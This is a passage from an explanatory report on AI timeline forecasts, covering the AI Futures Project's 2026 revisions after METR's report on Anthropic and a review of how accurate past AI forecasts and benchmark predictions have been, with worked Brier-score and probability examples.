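In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the model's structure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so they added two other ways to estimate how far away it is. One extrapolates revenue growth, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the excess over 1x grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would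 correspond to an uplift of 20x. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or until about May 2028.

Present uplift is hard to measure and has a large effect on the forecast date. Kokotajlo considered 1.04x to be roughly the lowest plausible value. Using that value and keeping his other numbers unchanged puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030. The growth rate of uplift is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, but the first figure is the median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Part of the rise could come from surveying different people and averaging their answers differently.

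Other changes in August partly offset each other. The AI Futures Project began counting the time it takes to train a new AI model with better methods, which slows the feedback. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. The group also stopped assuming that human researchers alone would match today's pace of progress. If AI is already helping, effective compute has been growing faster than the group had assumed. The estimate of how much effective compute is required then has to rise too, or the forecast will be too early.

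In August, the group also changed what its forecasts mean. Until then, it had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some members had assumed they did not. All its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This change alone could make a new date earlier than an old one.

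### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Individual forecasters put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's previous median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028 and Lifland's was about 2030, so Lifland's forecast moved much further.

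They started from METR's central estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From these they calculated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Taking 80% of the increase directly gives 1.8x, as in the previous section, while taking 80% on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74x. They estimated that 1.7x puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that progress on other measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

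The December model had reduced this same effect. Its correction for diminishing returns may still be right, since it concerns how a given speed-up affects later progress. But the new evidence contradicts the model's low estimate of how much early AI systems would speed up research. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues examine several possible reasons for the error but reach no firm conclusion.

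A result this unlikely under the model could mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster completely trusted the model's 4%, and thought METR would report such a speed-up 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The report would raise their probability that the speed-up is real to only 23%. If METR would report a speed-up that wasn't real just 2% of the time, the probability would rise to 59%. To treat 1.7x as the likely value, a forecaster must therefore be very confident in METR's judgement, have other evidence, or already doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues do cite other evidence, but call METR's report the biggest single source.

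They then estimated the date in six ways:

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7x | METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point of capability | Staff estimates, or the assumption that useful automation began within the past year | December or July 2027 |
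| Davidson's simple feedback model | Assumption that software improvements alone sustain an acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research that AI automates | Anthropic's ratings | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in labour uplift | Staff estimates | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 4% of simulations reach 1.7x by November. In those that do, AI usually has good research taste already. In the median one, AI's research taste equals a typical human researcher's by September 2026.

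Outside evidence on that point is mixed. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. McCandlish's remarks about Anthropic's own research, mentioned earlier, suggest the opposite.

February is also not the group's final estimate. The dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations that also had a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most simulations that match the November figure alone.

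### How much depends on one source

The February date comes directly from METR's estimate, and METR's finding that progress has sped up supports some of the other dates. Two methods could work without METR's report. Extending Anthropic's automation ratings gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of uplift gives mid-2028. Those dates are six to twelve months before Kokotajlo's August median and about two years before Lifland's. Without the report, the group would still have had reason to bring its dates forward, but a much weaker case for 2027 over 2028.

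However, these two methods also depend on Anthropic's automation ratings and staff polls, which have the weaknesses described earlier. If Anthropic's researchers overestimate what Claude contributes, or if the company was partly catching up with competitors, several of the six dates are too early for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between methods that use data from different companies.

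The same people also chose the parameters for most of the methods. In August, the AI Futures Project had found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. It acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose the values before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

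Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the forecast's most important input, METR's estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the public debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Lifland and colleagues published their own modelling quickly and invited corrections, though they thought errors in it were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Improving their model can't correct an error in METR's estimate.

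Some readers who accept METR's findings still think the new dates are too early. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also notes that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can shift the date substantially. He thinks people who revised their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration.

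Naam objects more broadly that the group's forecasts don't match how AI performs at work. He estimates that the *AI 2027* scenario overstated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks AI can complete. If that length doubles every four months, the gap equals over two years of progress. His objection is strongest against the time-horizon method, which the group now weights less than uplift. But his data come from OpenAI and Google, so they also give reason not to assume that Anthropic's acceleration applies to the whole industry.

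The November forecast also applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause, and Anthropic has already postponed one training run. Allowing for a slowdown makes the forecast date later, just as allowing for disruption does in the surveys that assume none. For example, a forecaster might see a 60% chance of such a system by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If that forecaster also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance falls to 45% and the median moves past 2027. If companies do slow down and 2027 ends without such a system, the forecast will remain untested.

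## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, but the dates for many shorter-range AI forecasts have passed. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. They have often expected practical effects too early, though AI companies' revenue grew much faster than they predicted. This record is only weak evidence about whose forecasts of transformative AI to trust.

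### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, because someone can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier score rewards both skills. For yes-or-no questions it is

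Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose four out of five events happen:

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for each event | (5 × 0.25) / 5 | 0.25 |
| 80% for each event | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 | 0.16 |
| 95% for each event | (4 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 5 | 0.18 |
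| 90% for the four that happened, 30% for the other | (4 × 0.01 + 0.09) / 5 | 0.03 |

The 80% forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The 95% forecaster is overconfident, and the one miss hurts their score more than the extra confidence helps it on the other four events. The last forecaster scores best because they recognised which event was less likely.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system on questions from prediction markets. Lower scores are better, and someone who gave the correct answer a probability of about 80% every time would score 0.039. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. Scores can be compared only when forecasters answer the same questions, and rankings based on few results are unstable. Four Google DeepMind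 models ranked above the median superforecaster on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below that median by April as more questions resolved.

Arrival dates are much harder to score. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2032, nobody can score that probability until the milestone arrives or 2032 ends. Probabilities for earlier years can be scored sooner, but they usually reveal little about the forecaster's accuracy. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2025. It didn't arrive, so they get an excellent score of 0.01. A 1% forecast would have scored even better, but its absence was only 1.1 times as likely under that forecast as under the respondents' forecast, which is weak evidence that the 1% forecast was more accurate.

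Some forecasts will be hard to score even when they come due. One of the nine predictions for 2027 in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027," which doesn't specify what would count as AGI.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions contradicted each other considerably, and the most common ones put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasters may favor such dates because they are close enough to interest people but too far away for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions and past failed predictions.

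Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The main clue was that their public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Without that result, the study is no evidence that AI researchers know as little as everyone else about when AI will arrive, though the correction doesn't show that researchers know more.

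Disagreement among predictions is a more robust sign of error. AI Impacts notes that when predicted dates span about a century, most of them must be wrong, though their combined distribution could still be informative. It also finds that, except for the oldest, past predictions are distributed similarly to recent ones. This is weak evidence that forecasters respond little to new information.

Counting failed predictions gives a biased picture. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so every predicted date that has passed was too early, but nobody can identify the dates that are too late until it arrives. Suppose ten people predict dates ten years apart, from 2000 to 2090, and AI arrives in 2045, the average of their dates. In 2026, three of them would already have been wrong, and the group would look too optimistic even though its average was correct.

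The median waits in recent surveys fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 24 years, and in 2024 they expected it in 18 years. But in 2016 they expected it in 45 years, so AI researchers haven't always predicted a wait of about 20 years.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five predictions in detail, beginning with those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference. These case studies can show how forecasters went wrong, but not how often, because there are only five and they were chosen for their fame.

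### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned some of the first well-documented forecasts of benchmark scores in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) singles out MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from high school to postgraduate level.

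The best model in 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters' median for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Their range was about 40% to 60%, though restrictions on the platform may have made it too narrow. A Google model scored 50.3% by the first deadline, in 2022, about three years early. By 2025, leading models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU. Progress was slow on the benchmark that tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering, and Steinhardt worried that capabilities were improving faster than safety.

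The 2016 AI Impacts survey also covered narrow tasks, and a few of the forecast dates have arrived. The combined forecasts were 2024 for translation, 2026 for writing high-school essays and 2027 for driving trucks. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023, roughly three years earlier than forecast. However, deciding when AI first met each milestone takes judgement, because the survey didn't tie the milestones to a particular test.

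In a larger exercise in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
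|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated group's figures should range from 0% to 100% and average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' figures were far below that average, and the superforecasters' were even lower. But the four results share causes, such as faster general progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

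Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule that the trend would continue. Forecasters therefore need a good reason to depart from a trend line, at least over a few years.

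A survey of forecasts for 2025 had better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts by 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who found the survey through the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed did.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
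|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
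| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The second starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced around the time of the survey. Only some respondents had seen these scores.

On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking skills. Faulty tests may partly explain the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score around 84% unless it also passed some of the faulty tests.

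The outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, and Epoch AI calculates that a forecaster who started from the correct $6.4 billion but assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each question, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

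LEAP's panellists underestimated progress by more than Steinhardt's forecasters did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though on an earlier set of problems, so the comparison isn't exact. The institute still concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

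### Predictions by insiders

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve, according to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He gave no probability for either prediction and didn't say whose code he meant.

The first date was wrong for the software industry as a whole. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction more than six months later, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. These are a chatbot's estimates, but they are so far below 90% that the prediction would be wrong even if they were imprecise.

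Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumed more charitably in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that Amodei meant his own company, but still concluded seven months later that the claim wasn't true. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later said that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May, though the two statements may count different things. By either measure, Amodei correctly predicted where Anthropic was heading but not how quickly it would get there. Daring Fireball, which had expected to mock the prediction, decided after a year that his main mistake was putting it too simply.

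Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and that date hasn't passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%. Its author gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but would have preferred a more precise one with intermediate steps that outsiders could check.

### Graded scenarios and annual predictions

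Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next five years of AI in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as almost entirely right, though the reviewer had already worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and so isn't independent. The reviewer also lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than he predicted. The wave of AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not appear.

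In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimated that measurable quantities progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

The 65% depends on how the group weighted its predictions. It averaged over categories because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, and it thought those mattered less. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. For the 80% time horizon, the pace was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the group's original graph contained an error.

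The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $18 billion in the scenario and about $20 billion in reality. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead, while the group now thinks the actual lead was at most two months. A reader asked how the group could grade that prediction without naming the leading company.

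The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the main change was in the group's estimate of how large this speedup already was when it wrote the scenario. The speedup's growth since then had fallen short of the group's expectations by much less. A forecaster can therefore get a bad grade for misjudging conditions at the time of the forecast, even when the predicted rate of change is about right.

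None of these grades applies to the group's probability distributions. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected slower progress than the scenario described. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence at some point between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

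*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post by one reader, grades eight of its main predictions. Three were on track, two were open and two were too early to judge. The eighth, that openly available models would fade, had clearly failed.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest record. It ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its ten predictions from 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. It correctly predicted that a Chinese company would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, which happened in web development with Kimi K3. One of the wrong predictions was that a major retailer would report that AI agents accounted for more than 5%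 of its online sales.

State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of its 69 graded predictions since 2018 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The editors choose the predictions and grade them themselves, sometimes generously. For example, they counted a prediction of the first model with ten trillion parameters as correct because Microsoft had demonstrated training for models of up to 32 trillion. They don't attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. A 48% success rate would be excellent if they had given each event a 20% chance, but poor if they had given each an 80% chance.

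The editors find that their forecasts were usually wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

### Whether the errors have a direction

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host quoted by Epoch AI, has described a common view of these results, which is that AI has become more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as quickly as those with long timelines predicted. Much of the record fits this view. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress on MATH, the Mathematical Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro and Diplomacy. They expected too much too soon from AI-written code, propaganda and shopping agents, and they overestimated how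 much the American public would worry about AI.

Revenue is the most important exception, since it measures what customers will pay. Even the unusually bullish respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated it by about half. Cotra, who came third out of the 421 respondents, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern.

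Her forecasts for 2026 fit the pattern better. By early March she thought she had clearly underestimated time horizons on software tasks. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored ten further predictions with five months of the year left. AI had begun to prove dozens of obscure theorems, but it was unclear whether this met her milestone of a paper in a top mathematics journal. It still couldn't do some practical tasks on her list, such as planning a wedding.

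The bias on benchmarks may also be fairly recent. Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. He cites a 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon.

Part of the benchmark error may arise because scores follow an S-shaped curve when capability improves steadily, rising fastest in the middle. Suppose steady improvement raises a model's score from 7% to 17% in the first year. Adding ten points a year would give 47% after four years, but the S-shaped curve gives 80%. The forecasters' errors mostly match this explanation. Their forecasts were too low on MATH, Cybench and OSWorld, where scores started between 7% and 35%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where scores had already reached 72%.

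The apparent direction of the errors also depends on who made the forecasts. Outside forecasters answered most of the benchmark questions, whereas several of the claims about practical effects came from company leaders or writers who expected AI to transform society soon. If such people generally predict early dates, their errors don't show that practical effects always come late. A forecaster who had assumed they do, and added several years to every date, would have done badly on revenue.

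### Whether anyone predicted algorithmic advances

Most of these forecasts concern scores and events, and forecasters didn't have to say which new methods would produce them. The State of AI Report is an exception. In 2020, it correctly predicted that attention-based networks, the family that includes the transformer, would spread from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. In 2022, it predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as Chinchilla. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens, just under ten times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, and the report counted its prediction as a success. Both predictions were about wider use of existing methods.

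The State of AI Report predicted the size of an efficiency gain once. Its 2021 edition said that small hybrid networks would match the best result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. Google's MaxViT came close to that result, scoring 89.53% against 90.88%, but it used about a fifth of the parameters. The editors counted the prediction as a success, although their own rules count a prediction as only partly right if it gets the direction right but misses a stated threshold.

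Reasoning models are a harder test of forecasts, because they changed how fast several capabilities were improving. The report's editors predicted in 2024 that an openly available model would surpass OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek-R1 soon did. But o1 already existed, so they were predicting how fast others would copy it. They did not mention training models to reason at length in any of their ten predictions from 2023.

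Kokotajlo has a better claim to have predicted reasoning models. The *AI 2027* website credits his 2021 post with predicting the rise of two techniques central to them: chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and spending more compute on each answer. This claim comes from his co-authors, and it covers the arrival of the techniques but not how much capability they would add. Other forecasters got the overall direction right without naming a method. Hobbhahn, for example, guessed that Cotra's Biological Anchors model assumed too little algorithmic progress.

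Forecasters can allow for such advances without predicting them individually. In the earlier worked example, a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and physical compute grows 5x a year. Suppose the 3x annual growth in algorithmic efficiency includes tenfold advances that arrive at random, once every four years on average. Ordinary refinements then contribute about 1.7x a year. There is a 44% chance that no tenfold advance arrives before the milestone, which then takes 3.2 years to reach. A single advance within the first 2.2 years shortens the wait to 2.2 years. Even a forecaster who knew the long-run average exactly would still be uncertain about the milestone's date by a year or more.

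### What short-range accuracy says about arrival dates

A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmarks well has shown some understanding of current trends. But short-range questions hardly test the other judgments needed to forecast when transformative AI will arrive: how capable AI must be to count as transformative, whether progress will speed up or slow down, and how benchmark scores relate to real work.

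Two of the studies looked for a connection between short-range accuracy and longer-range views. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with people's estimates of long-term risks. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

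Epoch AI uses Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, to illustrate why. Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. He and Lifland could make identical benchmark forecasts and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does as a measure of progress towards it. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore wouldn't help to settle their disagreement, but evidence about practical work would.

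Questions with later deadlines will be more informative. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters gave it, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it less than 1.1 times the probability that experts did. AGI arriving early can therefore count much more against forecasts of a late arrival than a few years without AGI can count against forecasts of an early one.

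Before any milestone arrives, outsiders can check whether a forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, as it should. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and thinks an experiment has a 50% chance of succeeding. If they expect to say 60% next year after a success, they should expect to say 20% after a failure. If they would still say 40% after a failure, the average is 50%, and that should be their forecast now.

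This rule applies to probabilities for a fixed date, but medians can move predictably without any mistake. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, the median is still ten years away, so it has moved a year later. The probability of arrival by the original date has fallen from 50% to 46%. But there was also a 7% chance that the milestone would arrive in the first year, which would have raised that probability to 100%, so the expected change was zero.

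The AI Impacts median date for high-level machine intelligence became earlier in each of the three surveys after 2016, although each year without its arrival should have pushed the date later. This suggests that researchers were slow to respond to progress they could have expected. The evidence isn't strong, since three revisions in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they show less sign of a slow response.

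Forecasters can correct a consistent error once they notice it. After the first results from his 2021 competition, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the 2023 results on MATH and MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.
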